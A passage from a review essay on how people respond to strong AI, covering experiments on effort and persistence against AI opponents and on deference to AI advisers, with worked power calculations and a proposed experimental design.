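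In another experiment, one person traded with computer traders after being told that they followed the theoretically correct strategy. Prices differed from the asset's true value by half as much as in markets made up only of people. As in the simplified version of the auction, both the traders and what the person was told about them had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

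Few of the 90 experiments were designed to study how people react to machines, and results vary even among more recent studies that were. Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that knowing for certain that an algorithm was present did not significantly change how much firms colluded in a laboratory market, although participants seemed to regard algorithms as more disruptive.

### A design for the next experiment

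An experiment on whether "superhuman" makes players abandon the attempt to win could follow these steps:

- Cross at least two descriptions with at least two opponents. The descriptions might be "an AI" and "an AI that has beaten the best human players under these rules". The opponents could be two such AIs with different styles, one that attacks early and one that builds up slowly.
- Keep every description true of every opponent it accompanies. If that is impossible, tell players the odds of meeting each opponent and draw one at random. Ask some people outside the experiment what they take the words to mean, because "trained to play optimally" can be true and still mislead.
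- Assign each player at random, and run all the conditions over the same days. Keep everything else the same, including any chat messages from the AI, which varied with the condition in the StarCraft II study.
- Preregister one main measure of abandoning the goal, along with the statistical test. It could be whether a player says before the first move that she is no longer trying to win, or whether she passes up attacks that players of her rank usually make.
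- Ask half the players, chosen at random, to estimate the odds before they play. The other half will show whether the question itself changes how people play. Keep players who doubt the description in the analysis.

Taking one measurement before the match starts is especially useful because the AI hasn't done anything yet, so any difference between the groups can only come from the description. Once play begins, a player who has read "superhuman" may defend more, and the AI will respond to her defence. Her later behaviour still shows the label's total effect, but part of that effect comes through the opponent's responses.

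How many players this takes depends on how large a change the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose 20% of players abandon the goal when they read "an AI", and the researchers want to detect a rise to 35% among those who read the stronger description. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

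The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.20 and *p*₂ = 0.35, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 players per group, and smaller effects need far more.

| Share who abandon the goal with the stronger description (20% without it) | Players needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% | 79 |
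| 35% | 135 |
| 30% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,090 |

Testing both descriptions with each of two opponents doesn't require more players if the researchers only want to measure the label's average effect, because each group of 135 can be split between the opponents. They need many more to find out whether the label matters more with one opponent than with the other. To detect a label that raises abandonment from 20% to 35% with one AI and has no effect with the other, they would need about 250 players in each of the four combinations, or nearly 1,000 in total.

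If researchers assign descriptions by session, they need to allow for possible similarities among players in the same session. They multiply the required number of players by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of players per session and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 players per session and a correlation of only 0.05, the 135 players per group become about 263. Researchers also need to run each description in several sessions. If everyone who reads "superhuman" plays in the same session, any difference could come from the session itself, however many players they recruit for it.

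## Measuring effort and persistence against a stronger machine

A label can change a bid or a guess in seconds, but players usually give up against a strong opponent more gradually. They try a little less hard in each match, then skip one, then stop coming back. To find out whether a stronger machine causes this, researchers have to measure effort in a contest where trying less hard isn't the sensible response, as it often is for the weaker player in a lottery contest.

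Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, got round this problem with an unusual prize rule.

### A race against a robot arm

Sixty students each raced a robot arm for ten rounds of two minutes. The student and the robot each counted the Gs in a string of 20 characters and put a block in a bin marked 3, 4 or 5. A right answer earned a point, and a wrong one stopped the student from submitting another answer for ten seconds. The robot's speed varied at random from round to round, so it finished with about 5 to 45 points. The prize also varied at random, from 10 cents to $3.80.

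A lottery decided who won the prize, and the student's chance was

*p* = (student's score − robot's score + 50) / 100

A student who scored 20 had a 65% chance of winning against a robot that scored 5, and a 25% chance against one that scored 45. In both cases, one more point would have raised the student's chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 2 cents if the prize was $2. Someone who cared only about the money and the effort would therefore work equally hard against a fast robot and a slow one.

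The students didn't quite do this. They scored 0.043 points lower for each extra point the robot scored (p = 0.002). That adds up to 1.72 points between the slowest robot and the fastest, or 8.4% of the average score. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.8 points, so the effect is probably real but small. With an average prize of $1.95, the 1.72-point drop cost a student about 3 cents per round.

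The robot at its fastest far outperformed these students, none of whom scored more than 35 in any round. Most of them kept working anyway, but the prize rule gave them a good reason to, because it rewarded losing by less, which StarCraft does not. A student who did nothing against a robot that scored 45 had a 5% chance of the prize, and each point the student scored raised that chance.

The robot's speed also affected how the students felt. On a five-point scale, they liked the fastest robot about 0.6 points less than the slowest. Their confidence in their own ability to do the task fell by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, although the task stayed the same. The fall was nearly as large after Kshirsagar and colleagues allowed for each student's score in that round, so it wasn't just a reaction to a bad score. Some students may have taken the question to mean "compared with the robot",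 which would make a lower rating reasonable. But if they did come to doubt themselves, that could discourage them as much as overrating the robot would.

### Loss aversion as an explanation

Kshirsagar and colleagues expected students to ease off against a faster robot because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In the theory they used, what counts as a loss depends on what you expected. Missing a prize hurts more if you had a 70% chance of it than if you had a 10% chance. They write the value of a round to the student as

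*U* = −*C*(*e*) + *pv* + *p*(1 − *p*)*v* − *λp*(1 − *p*)*v*

Here *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort, *p* is her chance of winning and *v* is the prize, so *pv* is the money she can expect to win. The next term is the pleasure of winning when she might have lost, and the last is the disappointment of losing when she might have won. *λ* is the weight she gives disappointment relative to pleasure. If *λ* is 1, the last two terms cancel and the robot's speed makes no difference to her effort.

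If *λ* is 2, everything except the cost of effort reduces to *p*²*v*. A 30% chance of $2 is worth only 18 cents to her, although it pays 60 cents on average. The value of another point now depends on how far behind she is.

| Chance of winning $2 | What one more point adds in money | What it is worth with losses weighted double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 30% | 2 cents | 1.2 cents |
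| 50% | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 70% | 2 cents | 2.8 cents |

The difference arises because expected disappointment is greatest when the chance of winning is 50%. A student with a 30% chance who tries harder moves towards that point, raising her hopes along with her chances, while a student with a 70% chance who tries harder moves away from it.

The theory makes two further predictions, and the experiment supports neither. The first is that people work harder for bigger prizes, but raising the prize from 10 cents to $3.80 was associated with only 1.15 extra points, which could have been chance (p = 0.073). The second is that a fast robot discourages people more when the prize is large, but the estimated effect was close to zero and in the opposite direction (p = 0.814).

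Kshirsagar and colleagues note that the model would still fit if people cared about winning the lottery itself, whatever the prize, but they doubt such a model would be useful in many other settings. In their experiment, a robotic voice read out the student's chance of winning every five seconds, and they wonder whether this helped keep her attention on the odds rather than the money.

I'd add a simpler possibility, that some students misunderstood the prize rule. One wrote that they worked less hard against a faster robot because their efforts "would have less gain". This is wrong in money terms, though it would be right in many ordinary contests. All the students had taken a quiz on the rule, but people can pass a quiz and still fall back on habit during a race. The distinction matters because clearer instructions could correct a misunderstanding but probably wouldn't remove loss aversion.

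A fast robot does not seem to discourage people more than a fast person does. The students never raced a person, but Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed an earlier contest by Gill and Prowse in which one person worked after seeing another's score. For each extra point the first person scored, the second scored 0.045 points fewer on average, almost the same drop as with the robot. The tasks were different and the estimate for people is less certain (p = 0.089), so the similarity may be a coincidence.

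### Working more slowly or not at all

An average fall of 1.72 points could mean that every student worked about 8% more slowly against the fastest robot. It could also mean that one in twelve did nothing, which is much closer to giving up, while the rest worked as before.

There was at least some of this in the robot race. Nobody scored below 8 in the first three rounds, but from the fourth round on, somebody scored zero in every round but one. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.7 in the first round to 6.9 in the last, while the average rose from 19.7 to 22.0. It looks as though practice made most students faster while a few began to choose which rounds were worth playing. One student said they had skipped rounds in which the prize was too low or the robot too hard to beat. Under this rule, it makes sense to skip a round because the prize is low but not because the robot is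 fast, since a point was worth just as much against a fast robot as against a slow one.

The same student said they hadn't really seen the task as a competition. The robot's predicted score was on the screen, and they treated it as a personal challenge "to get as close to that number as possible". The student's goal had shifted from beating the robot to coming close to its score. This did no harm in the rounds they played, because every point counted under either goal. A measure of effort would not detect the shift, since the student would count letters as fast as possible either way.

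Researchers should separately report at least how many people start a round, how long they keep going, and how fast they work while playing. The analysis should also include people who quit. If a strong opponent drives away the weakest players, the average score among those who remain will rise, and the opponent will seem to have improved people's performance.

People can also respond in opposite directions, which an average hides. Most of the students who said the robot affected them competed harder when it was slow, but a minority competed harder when it was fast, including one who tried hardest when the chance of winning was lowest.

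### AI opponents in online games

Online games let researchers follow large numbers of people who play because they want to. In *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter?*, published in MIS Quarterly, Yuan, He and colleagues studied a multiplayer racing game that first used computer opponents that followed fixed rules and later introduced AI-powered ones. The researchers matched similar players and used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change among players who didn't meet the new opponents from the change among those who did. On average, the new opponents led people to play less and perform worse.

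Both kinds of opponent were machines, so a general dislike of playing against computers can't easily explain the result. Yuan and colleagues found that the AI opponents made races more competitive, which discouraged people, but also more immersive, which encouraged them. People played most and did best when a moderate share of their opponents were AI.

The fall in performance is harder to interpret than the fall in playing time. If a game ranks drivers by finishing place, a better opponent pushes everyone else down the order even if they drive as well as ever. Having players drive some timed laps alone would measure effort better. Playing less isn't clear evidence of discouragement either, since people stop playing for many reasons, but it isn't an automatic result of facing faster opponents.

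The racing game is also the best evidence here on whether experienced and competitive players give up first, as Chua and colleagues suggest. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with highly skilled players and those who played mainly for the competition more receptive to the AI opponents than others were. I'd give this more weight than the comments of a few synthetic experts because it comes from real players in a real game.

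This evidence is inconclusive because a skilled driver is closer to the AI's level than a beginner is, so the gap may be small enough to interest her rather than discourage her. She would lose that advantage against an AI that was far better than everyone. In the robot race, students who described themselves as more competitive were, if anything, slightly more discouraged by a fast robot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.254).

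*Match experiences affect interest* also suggests that the gap in skill matters. It analysed about six million matches in the online game Everybody's Marble, with more than 262,000 players over 42 days. People were more likely to quit the game after being matched with much stronger opponents. They were more likely to keep playing after facing weaker opponents than evenly matched ones, whereas in the racing game people played most against opponents of about their own level. In both games, a much stronger opponent was a poor choice for keeping people playing.

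Weak AI opponents can have the opposite effect to strong ones. The shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds added AI-controlled players in 2020, and *Interlopers or Catalysts?* reports that this increased playing time and teaming up with friends, especially among novices. University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) puts the increases at about 50% for playing time and 28% for team play. The designers made these AI players less skilled than people but hard to tell apart from them. According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026), the approach works as long as people don't know which opponents are AI.

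The researchers argue that beginners who beat an AI play more because they take the win as a sign of their own ability and become more confident. They support this with a mediation analysis, which tests whether the data fit such a chain of causes but can't prove that confidence caused the extra play. The explanation also fits the robot race, where students felt less able when they faced a faster robot. In both cases, people seem to have judged their own ability partly by the opponent they happened to face.

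### Leaving because it isn't fun

A player may stop playing against a superhuman AI because she finds machines dull, not because she has concluded that she can't win. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) combined 25 results from nine studies of people playing against human and computer opponents. Enjoyment and related measures, such as motivation, were about 0.63 standard deviations lower against a computer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the average person playing a human scores higher than roughly 74% of those playing a computer.

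These studies include little information about how strong the computer was. Of the 20 studies that Ito reviewed, eight described the opponent as a "computer" and three as an "AI", and only one isolated how intelligent the opponent seemed. So if people quit more often against a superhuman AI than against a person, we can't tell whether they quit because it was stronger or because it was a machine. It is more useful to compare the superhuman AI with an AI at the player's own level. Researchers can also ask people whether they want another match. Two of the reviewed studies recorded that choice, which is at least closer to persistence than a rating of how much fun the last match was.

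### When people work harder

Some people respond to a stronger machine by speeding up. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes experiments by Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand. In each experiment, about 75 students believed they were competing with an "artificial agent" on visual puzzles. The agent was a recorded video of a pulsating blob. After 24 puzzles, the researchers used invented scores to tell some students that the agent had beaten them and others that they had beaten it. The rest heard nothing about scores.

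In the next set of puzzles, students who believed they were behind didn't solve more than the others, but they reached their correct answers faster. They might have hurried because they had lost interest, but then we would expect them to get fewer answers right, and they didn't. Since the agent never did anything, the effect came only from telling students about a single result, which is different from telling them that the opponent is better than any human. The groups were small, with about 25 students each.

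Spatola and Normand suggest that people treat a computer's score as a standard to beat because losing to a computer threatens their self-image less than losing to a person. But students who felt threatened by the agent were more likely to believe that such systems could improve. If you expect the machine to pull further ahead, its score is a less attractive target.

*Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive, 2024) reports a writing contest that allows a similar comparison with money at stake. Participants described either a future society or something they would invent if they could do so just by thinking, and they earned £5 if raters placed their text in the top 10% for creativity. One group of 688 people competed only with other people, while another group of 253 knew that they were also competing with AI-written texts.

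The second group competed against 224 texts written by ChatGPT, 43% of which finished in the top tenth of all entries, compared with about 4% of the group's own texts. A typical writer's chance of the bonus was therefore about 4% instead of 10%, although nobody told the writers this. They still spent longer writing than the first group, averaging 6.67 minutes instead of 5.98. Perhaps they were trying harder, or just found it harder to think of something a chatbot wouldn't. Their texts were about as creative as the first group's.

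The average may hide a difference between women and men. Women who knew they were competing with AI scored 0.152 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, while men scored 0.075 points higher, an increase that was not statistically significant. Bohren and colleagues had predicted a gender difference in advance, which makes the result more credible. However, the result for women weakened when they adjusted for personal characteristics, and five research assistants who rated all the texts found no significant gender difference. Even if the drop for women is real, it is much smaller than ChatGPT's lead of almost 1.9 points over the first group. I wouldn't conclude from this that AI opponents discourage women.

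In this contest, AI competition seems to have stimulated people if we look only at writing time, but to have discouraged them if we look only at women's creativity scores.

### An opponent that makes discouraging remarks

In Chua and colleagues' StarCraft study, the AI told players that they had a 90% probability of defeat. *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019) came close to isolating the effect of such remarks. Forty people played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that made either encouraging or discouraging comments. The comments were unrelated to how well people were playing, and the robot followed the same strategy throughout.

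In each round, players chose one of eight gates. They received a reward if the gate was unguarded and a penalty if it was guarded, and they could see both amounts and the chance of a guard. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard yields an average of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5 points. Until players saw their results after the last round, the robot's remarks were the only comment on their performance.

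To measure how well people chose, Roth and colleagues used a model in which the probability of picking a gate is proportional to exp(*λU*), where *U* is the gate's average value. The parameter *λ* (unrelated to loss aversion) measures how strongly a person favours the better gates, and is zero for someone who picks at random. Roth and colleagues estimated *λ* at 0.58 with encouraging remarks and 0.51 with discouraging ones, and conclude that discouraging remarks made people play less rationally.

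The difference is small. If one gate is worth a point more than another, a player with *λ* = 0.58 picks it about 1.8 times as often as the other gate, and a player with *λ* = 0.51 picks it about 1.7 times as often. There is also reason to doubt that the remarks caused the difference. Some players came back for a second session, in which the robot switched to the other kind of remark.

| Order of remarks | *λ* in the first session | *λ* in the second session |
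|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, then discouraging | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Discouraging, then encouraging | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The people in the second row chose better in both sessions, whichever remarks they heard. Both groups improved by a similar amount, even though the remarks became harsher for one and kinder for the other. Among these players, the differences between the groups seem to reflect who was in each group much more than what the robot said.

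Roth and colleagues' method may be more useful than their result. They also estimated how much weight players gave to the reward, the penalty and the chance of a guard, and researchers could use similar estimates to detect a goal shift. A player who has stopped trying to win and is trying to survive should give less weight to possible gains and more to avoiding losses, and this would show in her choices even if she never mentioned it.

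### Why some people ease off and others speed up

The size of the gap probably matters, since a slightly better opponent gives a player something to aim at and a vastly better one may not. The robot race data could test this, because the robot's speed ranged from very slow to faster than any student's. But Kshirsagar and colleagues fitted a straight line, which assumes that each extra point for the robot has the same effect. Their analysis therefore can't show whether students worked hardest against a robot near their own speed. They published their data, so others could check this.

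Repeated losses may also matter. Spatola and Normand's students got one piece of bad news and then a new set of puzzles. In the robot race, a slow opponent might follow a fast one, so students rarely had reason to think the next round was hopeless too. But someone who plays a superhuman AI all evening may lose every match. Researchers could study this by giving one group an opponent that is always far ahead and another group a mix of opponents, then comparing how the groups behave in a final round against the same opponent. They could also let people choose whether to play that round.

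We know less about the effect of stakes. The robot race offered at most $3.80 per round, and the prize had no clear effect. The writing contest offered £5. Neither study shows how people behave when a job or a professional title depends on the result. Large stakes might keep people trying for longer, or make them less willing to risk an embarrassing defeat.

Feedback may affect which goal players pursue as well as how hard they try. A student in the robot race could watch her score climb even while she was losing, and at least one student made that score her goal. A StarCraft player who sees only "defeat" after each match has less to encourage her. Showing her how long she lasted would let her see progress, but it would also give her a goal she could pursue instead of winning. An experiment could randomly vary whether players see their survival time and record whether those who see it attack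 less.

Such experiments need more people than the robot race had. With 60 students, the race had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.6 points between the slowest and fastest robots, just below the 1.72-point fall it found. Researchers would need about 200 people to detect a fall half as large as that one. They would also need about 200, in two groups of 100, to show that a fast robot discourages people under one kind of feedback and has no effect under another.

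## Measuring deference to an adviser that is usually right

Researchers can count how often people defer to an AI adviser, which they can't do with an AI opponent. Deciding how much deference is too much is harder, because the usual definition counts every wrong answer a person accepts as overreliance, even if it was sensible to accept nearly all of the adviser's answers.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

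In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with separate steps. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the person followed the AI or would have given the same final answer anyway.

Suppose a woman estimates the ages of eight people from photographs, and an answer within two years of the truth counts as right.

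| Person | True age | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 0.5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| E | 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| F | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | undefined |
| G | 35 | 55 | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| H | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

Researchers can summarise her behaviour in four ways:

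- **Weight of advice** is (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer), or how far she moved towards the AI. For person B it is (25 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.5. Her average over the seven people where it can be calculated is 0.64.
- **Switching rate** is how often she adopted the AI's answer after starting with a different one. She did so for four people out of seven, or 57%.
- **Following wrong advice** is the usual measure of overreliance. The AI was wrong about C, E and H, and she adopted its answer for two of them, or 67%.
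- **Rejecting right advice** is the usual measure of underreliance. The AI was right about five people, and she ended with a different answer for B and D, or 40%.

Weight of advice and switching rate would be the same if the AI had been right about everyone, so we can't tell from either whether she deferred too much. Following the AI on H counts as overreliance, even though it cut her error from 20 years to 10. She agreed with the AI about F from the start, so it didn't influence her there. If we exclude F, she rejected right advice 50% of the time.

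She was right about three people on her own and four with the AI's help, while the AI was right about five. The advice helped her, but she would have done better by copying it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Compared with that baseline, the combination tended to do better when the people were better than the AI and worse when the AI was better. The AI systems tested are old by now, but the pattern suggests that people advised by a superhuman AI may do worse than the AI would alone.

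### When overruling the AI pays

Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its user catches and corrects 25 of its 50 errors. She does better than the AI alone only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 25 (2.6%) of its 950 correct answers.

| Right answers she overrules | Share of the 950 | Her final score out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 975 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 965 |
| 25 | 2.6% | 950 |
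| 50 | 5.3% | 925 |
| 95 | 10% | 880 |

The user in the last row follows only half of the wrong advice and scores 880. A user who accepts everything scores 950, but would rank lower in a study that reported only how often people follow wrong advice. If both would have scored 700 alone, accepting everything adds 250 right answers and leaves all 50 of the AI's errors uncaught.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she overrules. She is more accurate than if she always accepted the AI's answers when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, or equivalently when *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. At 95% she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99%, more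 than 99 times.

Those ratios are hard to reach for someone who is worse at the task than the AI. She also gets little practice at spotting errors, because an AI that is right 99% of the time makes only about one error per hundred questions.

Researchers also have few errors to study when an AI is usually right. To estimate the share of errors that people correct, to within 10 percentage points either way, they need about 96 errors. That takes about 1,900 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, and 9,600 from one that is right 99% of the time. Planting extra errors reduces the number of answers needed, but then participants are no longer dealing with a strong adviser. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting many people and showing each of them 19 right answers and one wrong one, in random order, which keeps the adviser's accuracy at 95%.

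### Replacing your own judgement or weighing the advice

This arithmetic seems to support preemptionism, the view that a better judge's answer should replace your own reasons. The main argument for this view rests on the judge's better record, and Lange traces it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski.

On the total-evidence view, which Lange prefers, you weigh the AI's answer with your own reasons. Correct weighing usually leads to the same answer as replacement. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 95%, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of questions, and only the doctor is right on 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. The AI is therefore right in 89% of their disagreements, so a doctor who knows only that the AI disagrees should side with it every time.

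Even when an AI is usually right, a specific fact can show that it is probably wrong in a particular case. If its diagnoses are 95% accurate, the odds are 19 to 1 that a given diagnosis is right. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient has just returned from a region with malaria, which nobody entered in the record. If this fact is 30 times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right, the odds are now 30 to 19 that the AI is wrong.

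The best objection to preemptionism is that someone who had replaced all her reasons with the AI's answer would have to ignore the trip. An AI with a good average record may still lack relevant information about this patient. Lange adds that many AI systems give answers without reasons. A doctor who has dropped her own reasoning then can't justify the conclusion, and she may not notice when it stops fitting the patient.

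The best objection to the total-evidence view is that people may weigh the evidence badly. One of Lange's grounds for withholding deference is having a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider, and a user who likes to trust her own judgement can find one in almost any case. If an AI is right 95% of the time, and she corrects half of its errors but wrongly rejects more than 2.6% of its correct answers, she would do better to accept everything it says. Lange concedes that the account is demanding in practice.

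Lange also argues that weighing the advice keeps experts in practice and able to oversee the AI. But those benefits come from thinking the case through, which a doctor can do without giving her own conclusion much weight. She could write down her diagnosis, compare it with the AI's, and accept the AI's unless she can name a fact the AI didn't have. This takes time, but it keeps her in practice with little loss of accuracy.

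### Puzzles with an assistant that was right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Its three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. (In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5.) Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others.

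The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% rate at which people followed the faulty chatbot when they consulted it overstates its influence. Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for an answer before they could consult it, and its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although using it was optional and people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, and they would otherwise have done as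 well on those as on the rest, accuracy on those puzzles fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of every 100 times that people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed it about 80 times but gave only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without it.

The chatbot was right on about half of the puzzles. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, participants with access to it solved 51%, slightly more than they would have solved alone.

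The third experiment tested a way to reduce deference. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted more of the right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which helped.

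Even these more careful users might do badly with a strong adviser. Some of their rejections led to a different wrong answer, so they corrected only 37.1% of the chatbot's errors, and they rejected 7.8% of its right answers. At those rates, someone advised by an AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 questions would correct 19 errors and reject 74 right answers, ending with a score of 895. Rejecting answers at those rates raises the score only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. People would presumably overrule a better AI less often, so 895 isn't a forecast, but it gives reason to doubt that habits learned with a poor adviser will help with a superhuman one.

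Participants' confidence did little to help them spot the chatbot's errors. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, and those without it at 65.3%. In the third, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, but they rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised it.

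### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most studies of advice measure which answer people give, but sometimes the best response is not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, and almost all of its answers were wrong.

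Participants could always decline to answer. In the first four experiments, those with access to the AI could choose whether to see its advice. In the last, Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions on which people said "I don't know" or otherwise gave no real answer.

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
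|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among unpaid participants, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the AI must have led some people to give up right answers for wrong ones rather than just filling gaps in their knowledge. The unpaid participants' average confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

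Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering raised their expected earnings only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, participants saw a reminder of the payment before every question. Among those who could ask the AI for advice, payment raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8% and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Paid participants also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

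Paid participants with the AI got 16% of their answers right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who had answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often participants answered "I don't know", but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

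Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers don't describe giving them any record of the AI's accuracy, and never showed them its name. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models often got most of these questions right, so someone used to such models might reasonably think this one was more than 50% likely to be right, and therefore choose to answer. The participants lacked the information that Hullman and colleagues require before anyone calls a choice biased. These experiments show that deference can lead to worse results, but not that deferring was a poor decision given what the participants knew.

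The share of people who say "I don't know" is also a poor measure of overreliance on a strong AI, because an adviser that was right 95% of the time would, and should, reduce that share too. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually correct. No group got the same answers from a person or a search engine, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

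### Asking an adviser and letting it act

People may consult an AI without intending to defer to it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers tailored three AI advisers to each participant, using a questionnaire about values that participants had already filled in. One adviser recommended the decision the participant's values favoured, for reasons the participant shared. Another recommended the same decision for other reasons. The third started from the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. For example, it told participants who valued friendship above achievement to stay at home, because overextending themselves would be bad for the friendship.

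When people chose whom to ask, they picked the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. This preference weakened when they chose advisers for new tasks, and many then wanted no adviser. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about which adviser could act for them. Both figures come from the same six tasks, so the difference probably reflects how much control people would be giving up.

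The choices were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no right answers, so nobody could count how often people followed wrong advice. But the results show that simple counts can mismeasure deference. How often people consult an AI is a poor guide to how often they would let it decide. Someone can also agree with an AI's recommendation but not its reasons, so a matching final answer doesn't prove that the AI's judgement replaced their own.

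### Less effort with a better adviser

An older experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, compared AI advisers of different accuracy. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability (Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and they knew which kind they had (HBS AI Institute, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*). Their judgements could be checked against real scores because the applicants' data came from an international skills test.

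Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 to a recruiter. Checking the AI's answer takes effort she values at $1, corrects half of the AI's errors and never makes a right answer wrong.

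| AI's accuracy | What checking is worth to her | Does she check? | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.25 | Yes | 87.5% |
| 85% | $0.75 | No | 85% |
| 99% | $0.05 | No | 99% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% leads to worse decisions, but the recruiter is acting rationally. After allowing for her effort, a decision is worth $8.50 to her with the 85% AI and $7.75 with the 75% AI. Her employer, who doesn't share the effort of checking, gets fewer right decisions. At 99% the problem disappears, because the AI alone is more accurate than the 75% AI with a diligent checker. So Dell'Acqua's result doesn't imply that people will do worse with a superhuman AI than with a mediocre one.

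His groups of recruiters also differed in the AI they had and in what they knew about it. The recruiters with the 75% AI may have paid attention because they saw it make mistakes, or because they had read that it would. This is the same difficulty as separating an opponent effect from an information effect.

### Strong advisers and deliberately bad ones

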